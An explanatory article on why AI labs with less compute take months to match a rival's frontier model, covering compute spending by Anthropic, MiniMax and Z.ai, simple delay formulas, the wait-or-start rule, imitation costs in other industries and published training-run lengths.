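# Why AI labs with less compute take time to catch up after a frontier release

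## What a lab must do between a rival's release and its own model

The catch-up lag in AI is the time between the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable at that moment, and the release of a follower's model of equal measured capability. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains why this lag is hard to eliminate. Even if a lab knew on the day of a rival's release how to reproduce everything new in the rival's model, it would still have to train its own model, and the leader would move further ahead in the meantime. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for this training run, though real runs vary a good deal. In practice the follower knows less, so it must also spend time working out which methods succeed.

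The argument concerns labs that are short of compute, the processing work that AI chips do. Engineers measure compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), and companies report it in dollars in their accounts. A frontier lab is a developer whose models are among the most capable at the time. A compute-poor lab has at most about a tenth of a frontier lab's compute.

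Forecasters follow the lag because it limits how long a new capability, including a dangerous one, stays with a few companies. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. In October 2026 its *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, which anybody can download and run, six to seven months behind closed models. The lag also determines how long a leader could slow down before a rival caught up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for the whole field to slow its releases, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's share prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

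### The size of the compute gap

Epoch AI's essay says that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent together. Z.ai also goes by Zhipu AI, and its shares trade under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish accounts, which is why they turn up so often in work on this subject. The figures that Epoch AI assembled, in millions of dollars, cover unequal periods:

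| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | all of 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 6,800 |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 180 |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 192 |

R&D compute is everything a company spends on developing models. Inference is running finished models, here mostly for customers. Dividing the unadjusted totals gives a ratio of about 18, which is too high because only Anthropic's row covers twelve months.

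Full-year accounts allow a fairer comparison. Anthropic's prospectus gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025, Reuters reports. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists $194 million of research costs other than staff and depreciation, and $58 million for the cost of its services, so it probably spent at most about $252 million on compute. For Z.ai, Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* lists RMB 3,180 million of research expenses and RMB 428 million for the cost of revenue. That comes to about $500 million at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, including wages. Even if all of this money had gone to compute, Anthropic would have spent 9.7 times as much as the two companies combined. Subtracting Z.ai's entire wage bill of RMB 1,363 million, part of which belongs to other departments, raises the ratio to about 13. Epoch AI's figure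 of "over ten times" therefore looks right, and each company alone is further behind than that.

The gap in chips is harder to estimate, because the Chinese labs disclose their spending but not their chip counts. For the leading labs, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million. A million H100s are enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023.

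Z.ai, at least, has probably fallen further behind since. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* shows that Z.ai's research expenses, including wages, grew by only a third over the same period.

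### What outsiders can learn from a release

A lab trying to catch up must first find out what its rival has achieved. Much of this takes only days, because anyone with access can run the new model on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), check its price and time its answers. Price and speed also hint at the model's size, which is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the full versions, based on how quickly they run. Some developers also publish a technical paper or the model's weights, which are the final values of its parameters.

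Knowing that something works is just as useful. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has made a breakthrough, others know it is possible and work hard to reproduce it. Ideas also spread when researchers gossip or change employers. Competitors can study a model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it, or train on its outputs (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

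Labs usually keep private the full recipe for a model, which includes its architecture, data, settings and the order of its training stages. A published paper may cover part of this, but it will rarely list the attempts that failed, so a follower can easily repeat them. The protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 is an example of how little a follower may need to start. Before Google DeepMind published its paper, academics who wanted to reproduce the system knew the outline of the architecture, including its use of attention (a mechanism that lets a network weigh parts of its input against each other). They did not know the specific architecture, the training innovations or the loss functions, which are the formulas that score a model's errors during training. They still built a rival, but it was less accurate.

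### From experiments to a released model

**Experiments.** Once it has a target, the lab tests candidate methods on models small enough to train with little compute. A common test is the ablation, in which researchers remove or change one component and compare the results. Researchers retest the successful methods on larger models, because some gains shrink as models grow and others increase. This work uses experiment compute, which is all R&D compute except that used for final training runs. It includes compute for failed runs and for models that the lab never releases. Denain and Wu also count compute used outside the final run to generate synthetic data (training text that models write). The experiment-to-final ratio is experiment compute divided by the compute of the final runs it supported, and it roughly measures how much experimentation went into each model.

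A follower should need less experimentation than a leader, since it can skip ideas that the leader's success has made irrelevant. But a method that works with one lab's architecture, data and chips may need different settings with another's, which the follower has to find by testing. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that borrowed knowledge has not removed the need to experiment. That inference is reasonable, though the two labs may be spending some of that money on testing their own ideas.

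**Data.** The lab collects and filters text and often adds synthetic data. For later training it also needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way to check the result. Knowledge Atlas Technology reports that Z.ai's models learn from more than 10,000 environments based on real software engineering. A shortcut at this stage is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In the strict sense, those outputs are the other model's full probabilities for every possible next word, but most people now also use the term for training on the finished text. Epoch AI loosely guesses that distillation can make up for part of a tenfold compute gap.

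A lab cannot order a cluster of chips on the day of a rival's release and have it running that week. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's capacity in the first half of 2026 came from purchases made 12 to 18 months earlier, and that when Anthropic runs short it rents more, typically at a higher cost per unit, according to its prospectus. A follower in a hurry therefore mostly has to divert chips it already has from experiments or customers. Z.ai, for example, said in its results announcement that it had been short of compute since February 2026. In 2025 it bought most of its compute as a service from outside suppliers, and it lists their prices and reliability among its business risks. It has also had to write custom low-level code to make its GLM-5 model run well on Chinese chips, work that a lab with plenty of Nvidia hardware can skip.

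**Pretraining.** The final training run can now begin. In its long first stage, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. The speed depends on the number of chips and on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for Chinese labs that train on Nvidia's H800, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips.

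**Post-training** turns the base model into something people can use. In fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Denain and Wu assume lower chip utilisation here than in pretraining, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts. Z.ai built software that separates generation from training so that chips don't sit idle during long tasks.

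Post-training is relevant to Epoch AI's three-month figure because a lab can do several rounds of it on one base model. A follower may need a whole training run to match an advance in pretraining, but if the advance is in post-training, a follower with a good base model can use that model and skip pretraining, the longest stage. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs had reasoning models within months. They still needed the software and environments for reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, doubts that distillation alone can replace them.

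**Evaluation and release.** Before release, the lab tests the finished model for capability and safety and sets aside chips to serve it. To account for the time between spending and release, Denain and Wu match each company's compute spending to the models that came out one quarter later. The leader has this delay too. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI had finished o1 some time before announcing it, so a lag measured from the release date understates the leader's head start. A leader can also keep its strongest model for itself or for chosen customers, which leaves outsiders little to copy.

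These steps overlap in practice. When a rival announces a model, a lab already has experiments under way, a stock of data and perhaps a partly trained base model. The lag outsiders see can therefore be shorter than the time a full search and a full training run would take.

### When the follower cannot afford the run

Searching and training would both take time even if the follower could pay for a run as large as the leader's. Often it can't, which is a third cause of the gap. A run that occupies the leader's cluster for three months would take thirty months on a tenth of the chips at equal utilisation, and the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. A lab with so few chips either trains a smaller, weaker model or waits until it has more chips or better methods. Waiting helps because of catch-up algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given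 capability after some model has first reached it.

These causes look alike on a chart of benchmark scores because each leaves the follower some months behind. If the leader stopped improving its models, a follower delayed only by the search for a recipe and the training run would catch up after doing each once, but a follower without enough compute to match the leader's scale would stay behind until chips or methods improved enough, even if it knew the recipe well.

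Epoch AI's essay argues that compute-poor labs probably can't make up the whole difference, because a technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged, and frontier labs can also copy what their rivals publish. However, a lab with a tenth of the leader's total compute does not always face a training run ten times too big for it. Frontier labs divide their chips among customers, experiments and many models; Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference. A smaller lab can concentrate its chips on one run. It may also need less compute for the same result. The Chinese lab DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks with its R1 model, and Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at about a tenth of o1's, although it describes the o1 figure as speculative.

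American export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. With fewer chips, a lab has to do smaller training runs and its experiments are slower. Having fewer chips has much less effect on how long a training run takes, because the lab can choose a run that fits the chips it has. Epoch AI thinks that the controls, together with the difficulty of expanding chip production in China, make the gap between American and Chinese AI unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, though Chinese labs can also rent chips through cloud companies or obtain smuggled ones. It also guesses, without much confidence, that the capability gap has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has. If that is correct, controls that widened the compute gap would also lengthen the lag.

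## A simple model of the delay

A short formula is enough to show how the search for a recipe and the final training run combine into a delay. It is an illustration and comes from no published source. It treats compute as the main limit on a lab's speed, and it needs five quantities:

- F is the compute that the final training run needs.
- K is the R&D compute that the lab has per day.
- r is the experiment-to-final ratio the lab would need if it had no help from outside.
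- s is the share of those experiments that outside knowledge saves, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
- D is the sum of fixed delays that more chips would not shorten, such as negotiating for data or testing the finished model.

Suppose that the lab works on one model at a time and uses all its R&D chips first for experiments and then for the final run. Without help, the experiments need r times as much compute as the final run, or rF. Outside knowledge reduces this to r(1 − s)F. Adding the final run brings the total to (1 + r(1 − s))F, and dividing by K turns compute into days. The time T from the start of the search to the release is therefore

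T = D + (1 + r(1 − s)) × F/K

F/K is the length of the final run if it uses every R&D chip. If F/K = 60 days, r = 4 and D = 0, a lab that has to find out everything for itself spends 240 days on experiments and 60 on the final run, so T is 300 days. If outside knowledge replaces half of the experiments, T falls to 180 days. If it replaces all of them, T falls to 60 days.

So even with perfect knowledge, a lab still has to do the run, which was the point of Epoch AI's example of a three-month run. Knowledge can save at most r × F/K days, so it can save more time when r is larger. Perfect knowledge would shorten the wait from 120 days to 60 if r = 1, and from 600 days to 60 if r = 9. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its 2024 R&D compute for final runs, so r = 9 is realistic for at least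 one lab.

If the follower has a tenth of the leader's chips, F/K becomes 600 days, so even with perfect knowledge the follower needs twice as long to train the model as the leader needed to invent and train it. Perfect knowledge divides the total time by 1 + r, and a tenfold compute gap multiplies it by ten. If the follower's training run is as large as the leader's, knowledge alone can make up for the gap only when r is at least nine.

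Nobody has measured s directly. If s is high, company accounts should show a larger share of R&D compute going to final runs. Epoch AI found this pattern in MiniMax's spending but not in Z.ai's.

### Relaxing the assumptions

More chips let a lab run more tests in parallel, but researchers often need one result before they can design the next test. Suppose the longest chain of dependent experiments takes 180 days no matter how many chips the lab has. The search then takes either 180 days or the time the compute requires, whichever is longer. With s = 0.5, the compute requires only 120 days, so the chain raises T from 180 days to 240. The leader also has to wait for results, which reduces the benefit of having more chips. An outside hint helps the follower most when it lets the follower skip several experiments in the chain.

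The follower may also have begun its search before the rival's release. The formula counts the delay from the start of the search, but outsiders count it from the release. If a lab with a 120-day search began 90 days early and was on the right track, it has 30 days of experiments left, and its model comes out 90 days after the rival's instead of 180. Early work doesn't shorten the delay if the rival's success makes the lab's approach pointless. An early start also doesn't shorten the final run, F, unless the lab has already trained a base model that it can reuse.

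Labs usually develop several models from one research programme, which makes r harder to interpret. Suppose 240 days of experiments serve three models, each with a 60-day final run. Dividing all the experiments by all the final runs gives a ratio of 240/180, or about 1.3, so the formula would predict a wait of 140 days per model. But the first model arrives after 300 days, and each later one takes another 60. A ratio calculated from company accounts can therefore badly understate the wait for a model that needs new methods and overstate it for a routine successor. Labs also don't normally stop their other research during a final run. If half of a lab's R&D chips are still used for future models, the 60-day run takes 120 days, even if the lab already knows exactly how to train the model.

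Finally, the leader keeps improving during T. Suppose it improves steadily, and the follower copies the newest model it can see, takes 180 days, and then starts again. On the day of its release, the follower's model matches a leader's model that is 180 days old. The follower releases nothing better for the next 180 days, so just before its next release it is 360 days behind. On average it is 270 days behind, or one and a half times T. Starting the next project early would not help a lab whose chips are all busy, but frequent post-training updates to one base model would help.

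The next target will usually need more compute as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If the leader's runs grow fourfold in a year and the follower's compute grows only as fast as the chip stock, a follower that needs 60 days to match the leader's run today will need 73 days to match the leader's run a year later.

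### When waiting is faster than starting

Better methods work in the follower's favour because they reduce F. Let the compute needed for a given capability fall by a factor a each year. If a run would take L years when started today, a lab that first waits w years needs only 1/a^w as much compute and finishes after

w + L/a^w years

At the outset, each day of waiting delays the start by one day and shortens the run by L × ln(a) days, where ln is the natural logarithm. Waiting therefore brings the finish forward only if L exceeds 1/ln(a) years. This threshold is about 11 months when a = 3 and about 4 months when a = 16. A lab that faces a longer run finishes earliest if it waits until the run has shrunk to the threshold and then starts.

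Astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out the same rule in 1999 for computers that double in speed every 18 months. Their paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues), is half a joke, but the mathematics is sound. It found that any calculation of under 26 months finishes earliest if it starts immediately. For a calculation of 41.2 months, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a new computer and start then, which finishes about three months sooner than starting at once.

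The rule matters most to a lab with few chips, such as one that would need thirty months to do a run that takes a leader three. The table gives that lab's best plan at several values of a. All figures except a are in months.

| Yearly factor a | Shortest run for which waiting helps | Best wait before a 30-month run | Finish, counted from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29.6 | 0.4 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
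| 10 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 14.3 |
| 16 | 4.3 | 8.4 | 12.7 |

While it waits, the follower can use its chips for experiments, smaller models or serving customers. But waiting works only if somebody finds the better methods and those methods reach the follower. Even at a = 16, the frontier model is more than a year old by the time the follower matches it.

How fast a lab benefits may also depend on its size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates by extrapolation that two changes account for 88 percent of the gains in how efficiently language models used pretraining compute between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both save proportionally more compute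 in larger runs, so much of the apparent progress over time may come from the growth of training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If this estimate is right, a lab that stays small gains less by waiting. At the slower rate, a delay of any length barely helps the 30-month run in the table, so the lab would do better to get more chips or choose an easier target.

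### The nine-month limit

The same constant appears in an argument about how long a training run should last. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) models a lab with a fixed budget that wants as much compute as possible before a deadline. If the lab waits to buy chips, it gets better ones but has less time to use them. Its total compute is the performance of the chips at the start of the run multiplied by the time remaining. If performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, that product is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. A lab that plans a longer run will get less compute than a rival with the same budget that starts later on better chips.

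The limit on training time depends on which improvements are counted. If only hardware improves, at an estimated g = 0.281 (about 32 percent a year), the limit is 3.6 years. Adding algorithms that improve 44-fold in seven years, a figure from image recognition, lowers it to 1.2 years. Training budgets were growing even faster, and for a lab that also waits for more money, the limit is 6.5 months.

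A lab that can add new chips during a run has no reason to wait for a larger budget, because it can spend new money as it comes in. It still has reason to wait for better methods if it can't change its training recipe after the run starts. In a May 2026 update, Sevilla and colleagues included both effects, along with better hardware, and got 10.2 months.

Epoch AI has since revised the inputs. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar improving 1.35-fold, 1/g is 8.6 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2. This is the source of the often-quoted nine-month limit, which is shorter than the 11-month threshold for a = 3 because it includes hardware. Epoch AI also found that training runs for frontier language models had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and on that trend would reach the limit around May 2027, give or take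 two years. Longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so leaders that reach the limit will need more chips to keep their training compute growing as fast.

Because of the limit on run length, a lab with less compute can make up for only some of its missing chips by training for longer. If the leader trains for three months, a follower with a tenth of the chips can train for about nine months and get three-tenths of the leader's compute. It has to make up the remaining factor of 3.3 with better methods or a smaller target. This option shrinks as leaders lengthen their own runs, and it disappears once they train for nine months too.

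*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, argues that labs don't actually plan this way. The study used the 95 training runs, out of 746, that had enough information. The longest had lasted six months, which contradicted only the tightest version of the limit, then 5.4 months. But the average run used a chip design that was 2.54 years old and cost roughly twice as much per unit of compute as the best available, which wouldn't happen if labs carefully timed their purchases. If labs were trading time against hardware quality, longer runs should also have used worse hardware than shorter ones begun in the same year, but they didn't.

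Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, explained that researchers don't plan around new chips and methods because these arrive in jumps that nobody can forecast well. They also pointed out that a lab can reuse its chips after a run, whereas Sevilla and colleagues charged the whole purchase to a single run. The EleutherAI members are more than 95 percent confident that Sevilla and colleagues' model does not describe how labs have chosen the length of their runs, but they still find the limits themselves plausible.

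This objection is convincing about hardware, but it weakens the wait-or-start rule less, because the rule assumes that the lab already owns its chips and waits only for better methods. However, the rule also assumes smooth progress. A follower should wait for a breakthrough it expects next month even if its run is short, and should start even a long run if it expects no breakthrough for a year. The rule also assumes that the training recipe stays fixed during a run. According to the EleutherAI members, labs sometimes adopt new methods partway through, which reduces the advantage of starting later.

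### Experiments as the source of progress

So far the model has left the factor a unexplained, as if methods improved by themselves. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead attributes progress to the compute used for experiments. The paper forecasts the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that this horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

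Let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that a lab with training compute C has effective compute A × C, and let E be experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of research:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how strongly more experiment compute speeds up research. The exponent β measures how much harder each proportional improvement gets as A rises. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If A grew faster than that, the easy ideas would run out more quickly than new compute could offset, and progress would slow. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If experiment compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the stock of chips, then A grows about 3.1-fold, close to the common estimate of a = 3.

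They conclude that the time horizon grows in proportion to R&D compute, so halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of the horizon. To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where compute varies but the methods don't. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as the theory requires. They acknowledge that two families are limited evidence, and for Qwen they inferred the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

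The equations in Whitfill and colleagues' paper can be applied to a smaller lab, though the paper doesn't do so. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute for both experiments and training, both labs' compute grows at the same rate, and no knowledge passes between them. The two labs' methods then improve equally fast, but the follower's stay less efficient by a factor of 10^0.95, or about nine. Because the follower also trains with a tenth of the compute, its effective compute is about 89 times smaller than the leader's.

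The follower's lag is therefore the time the leader's compute takes to grow tenfold, which is 25 months at threefold growth a year. This lag doesn't depend on λ/β, because a higher value widens the gap in methods but also speeds up the growth that closes it. If the follower instead learned all of the leader's methods immediately, only the tenfold gap in training compute would remain, and the lag would halve to about 13 months. Removing the rest would require more compute or some other kind of help.

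Actual lags are shorter. On Epoch AI's index of model capability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The comparison is loose because not every developer of open models has a tenth of the leader's compute. Still, shared methods alone would not explain such a short lag with a tenfold gap in compute. Followers probably also gain from training on the leaders' outputs and from concentrating their chips on a few models. Whitfill and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore the time training takes, so the 13- and 25-month estimates are too short by at least the length of one final training run.

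### Whether researchers can replace chips

All of this assumes that compute, not staff, limits research. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which progress depends on both. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slowed the horizon's growth by 45 percent instead of 50. Including staff changed the forecast little, but this version assumes that a lab can partly replace compute with researchers.

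*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests that assumption and gets two opposite answers. In its baseline version, compute and researchers are strong substitutes, so a lab short of chips can hire more people and progress nearly as fast. The alternative version accounts for frontier experiments needing more compute as models grow. There the two are strong complements, and extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. Which version better describes a compute-poor lab depends on whether good researchers can find the recipe with small experiments.

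Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They think the best test would be for a lab to assign random amounts of staff and compute to its teams, then compare the results. That would be expensive, so they suggest first asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the compute or both.

Their own calculation includes staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI models as research assistants. They assume that this combined effort and algorithmic efficiency have each been growing about threefold a year, so a given percentage increase in effort yields about the same percentage increase in efficiency. This ratio of about 1 is close to the 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues use, although the labs have not published how they divide their spending among these inputs.

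AI assistants let a lab use chips to do some of a researcher's work, which makes it harder to treat researchers and chips as separate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. Epoch AI expects leaders to benefit most from AI assistants, since they can run more copies of the best models. In that case the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. A follower would have a smaller K for its experiments and less help deciding which ones to run.

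### The cost of imitation in other industries

Economists have studied how long imitation takes in other industries. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) uses data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. A competitor had already legally imitated 34 of them, and the original firms supplied estimates for the other 14. Imitation cost covers all costs of developing and introducing the imitation, including the factory and the start of production. Imitation time runs from the imitator's first applied research to the day the product went on sale, so it excludes any time the imitator spent hesitating beforehand.

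Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, imitation cost 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took 70 percent as long. At that rate, imitating a 300-day project would take 210 days, which corresponds to s = 0.375 in the formula for T with r = 4, no fixed delays and equal compute for both labs. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that s = 0.5 is not a pessimistic assumption. The firms in the sample were major companies, so the averages do not describe an imitator with a tenth of the innovator's resources.

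Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator needed either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, traces much of the variation in cost to a few factors, including the share of the original cost that went to research. The experiment-to-final ratio r measures something similar for an AI model.

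For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, even though the imitation was no better than the original. In many of these cases, the innovator's long experience with related products had given it know-how that its patents did not disclose and competitors could not easily get. Patents were a weaker obstacle. Firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent, and competitors imitated about 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

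## How long training runs take

Few developers publish how long their final training runs took. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest accounts. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the Olmo models, releases its data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished weights. Olmo 3 Think 32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on a dedicated cluster of 1,024 H100 chips.

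### The Olmo 3 timeline

| Stage | Chips | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, first part | 512 | 9.5 |
| Pretraining, second part | 1,024 | 35 |
| Midtraining | two runs on 512 each | 1.5 |
| Long-context extension | 1,024 | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | four runs on 256 each | 2 |
| Preference tuning | 64 per run | about 2, by subtraction |
| Reinforcement learning | not stated | 5 |

Ettinger and colleagues count the first four rows, which total 47 days, as pretraining. Midtraining is a short stage of training on text chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and code, and long-context extension teaches the model to handle longer documents.

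The pretraining figures include time lost to crashes and slow periods. The 32B model trained at 1,960 tokens per second per chip, and at that speed 1,024 chips would process its 5.5 trillion tokens in about 32 days. The run used as many chip-hours as the full cluster would use in 40 days, so crashes and slow periods apparently added about a quarter to the chip-hours needed. Starting on half the cluster added nearly five days to the run.

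Post-training took nine days, partly because the team could not tell in advance which settings would suit the new base model. For supervised fine-tuning, it spent 36 hours trying four learning rates at once (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters), then 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. For preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, a full sweep of learning rates needed only 18 hours, but an unstable cluster stretched the work over multiple days. Reinforcement learning took five days, at least one of which was lost to stability problems.

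After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. This increased the training time by 38 percent but the chip-hours by only about 8 percent. Late in a project, a run can take weeks but use relatively little compute, so a lab with few chips can manage a long run of this kind more easily than a second round of pretraining.

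Ettinger and colleagues stress that the 56 days largely reflect the time it took to apply their best recipe, which they had developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before moving quickly to 32 billion. Substantial changes or new research ideas could have made the work take much longer. A follower with perfect knowledge and a similar cluster would therefore need close to 56 days, although the team spent some of that time finding the right settings.

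### From GPU-hours to days

Most developers who publish anything give GPU-hours, which convert to days as follows:

days = GPU-hours ÷ (number of chips × 24)

DeepSeek V3, the company's flagship model of December 2024, took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours to train in full, according to DeepSeek's report as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). That would take 57 days on 2,048 chips. The often-quoted cost of $5.576 million assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

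More recently, the American start-up Arcee AI pretrained its open-weight model Trinity Large on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips in 33 days, or about 1.6 million GPU-hours, according to the company's write-up, *Trinity Large*. The model is a mixture-of-experts, so it uses only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The 33 days don't include context extension, post-training, or the time Arcee's partner DatologyAI spent generating over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the run.

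*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists GPU-hours by stage for a model built by continued pretraining, which means further training an existing base model on new text. The stages total about 53,000 H200 GPU-hours, not counting tests, retries or discarded runs.

| Training | What the figure covers | GPU-hours | Chips | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | whole run | 1.4 million | 1,024 | 56 |
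| Olmo 3.1 extension | reinforcement learning | 113,000 | 224 | 21 |
| Trinity Large | pretraining only | 1.6 million | 2,048 | 33 |
| Indic model | retained stages | 53,000 | 1,024 (assumed) | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | whole run | 2.8 million | 2,048 (assumed) | 57 |

GPU-hours from different chips and model designs are hard to compare. A common estimate of pretraining compute is six operations per token for each parameter in use, which gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large and 1.1 × 10^24 for Olmo 3. By this estimate, Trinity Large needed about a quarter more arithmetic than Olmo 3's pretraining, but it used about two-thirds more GPU-hours, even though its chips were newer and faster. A sparse model like Trinity Large needs less arithmetic, but the chips still have to store all 400 billion of its parameters and pass data to one another.

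Some published GPU-hour figures are also too low to give the real calendar time. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) multiplies the typical time per step by the number of steps, after removing outliers such as restarts and the saving of checkpoints (copies of the partly trained model). This is a fair way to compare model designs, but by design it gives fewer GPU-hours than the cluster would be billed for. If Olmo 3's published speed is typical of its run, this method would have missed about eight days of its pretraining.

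### Whether frontier runs are getting longer

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs get about 1.4 times longer each year (90 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). The estimate is based on 38 models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it was published. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the remaining growth of roughly 3.6-fold a year has to come from more chips, faster chips and better utilisation.

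Epoch AI projects that runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027. If so, a typical frontier run should have lasted about five and a half months in January 2026 and seven months in October. Pretraining for Trinity Large took a fifth of the January figure, but Trinity Large and Olmo 3 are both far too small to count as frontier models by Epoch AI's definition. No closed lab appears to have published the length of a 2026 frontier run, so the trend is still an extrapolation for the most relevant models.

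The open models show that a developer can choose a short run. Arcee AI had money for just over 30 days on its cluster, so it designed a model that could train in that time, using high sparsity to speed up training. Its post-training was light because pretraining had used most of the cluster time. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* reports 20 billion tokens of instruction tuning for the first release, compared with 17 trillion tokens of pretraining.

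The full schedule was longer than 33 days. Arcee AI said in *The Trinity Manifesto*, about two months before the preview, that the model was already in training. A reasoning version followed on 1 April 2026, according to Vultr's *Trinity Large Thinking*. Arcee AI also says that its peers' reinforcement learning runs last months. If post-training now takes that long, a trend in run length depends heavily on whether post-training is included.

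### Which stages more chips shorten

Pretraining benefits most from more chips, because they can process different pieces of text at the same time. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes tests on Aurora, a supercomputer with Intel chips. Efficiency stayed at about 90 percent when the number of GPU tiles (sections of a chip) rose from 384 to 12,288, so 32 times the hardware processed text about 29 times as fast.

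Extra chips can process text faster without making the model learn much faster. The chips process a batch of text, update the model's parameters and move on to the next batch. Extra chips mostly allow larger batches, and beyond a critical batch size, the additional text in each update improves the model little. Trinity Large's batch sizes imply about 140,000 updates, roughly one every 20 seconds, and each depended on the one before. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a higher critical batch size as a direct way to train faster on large clusters.

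The length of a reinforcement learning run depends more on how long each attempt takes. A model writes one token after another, so a single long attempt takes almost as long on a large cluster as on a small one. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a run in which an agent's session could contain up to 65,536 tokens. Writing all of them at 50 tokens per second would take about 22 minutes, and many agents also have to wait for programs to run. Once most attempts in a batch have finished, the chips are nearly idle until the last few are done.

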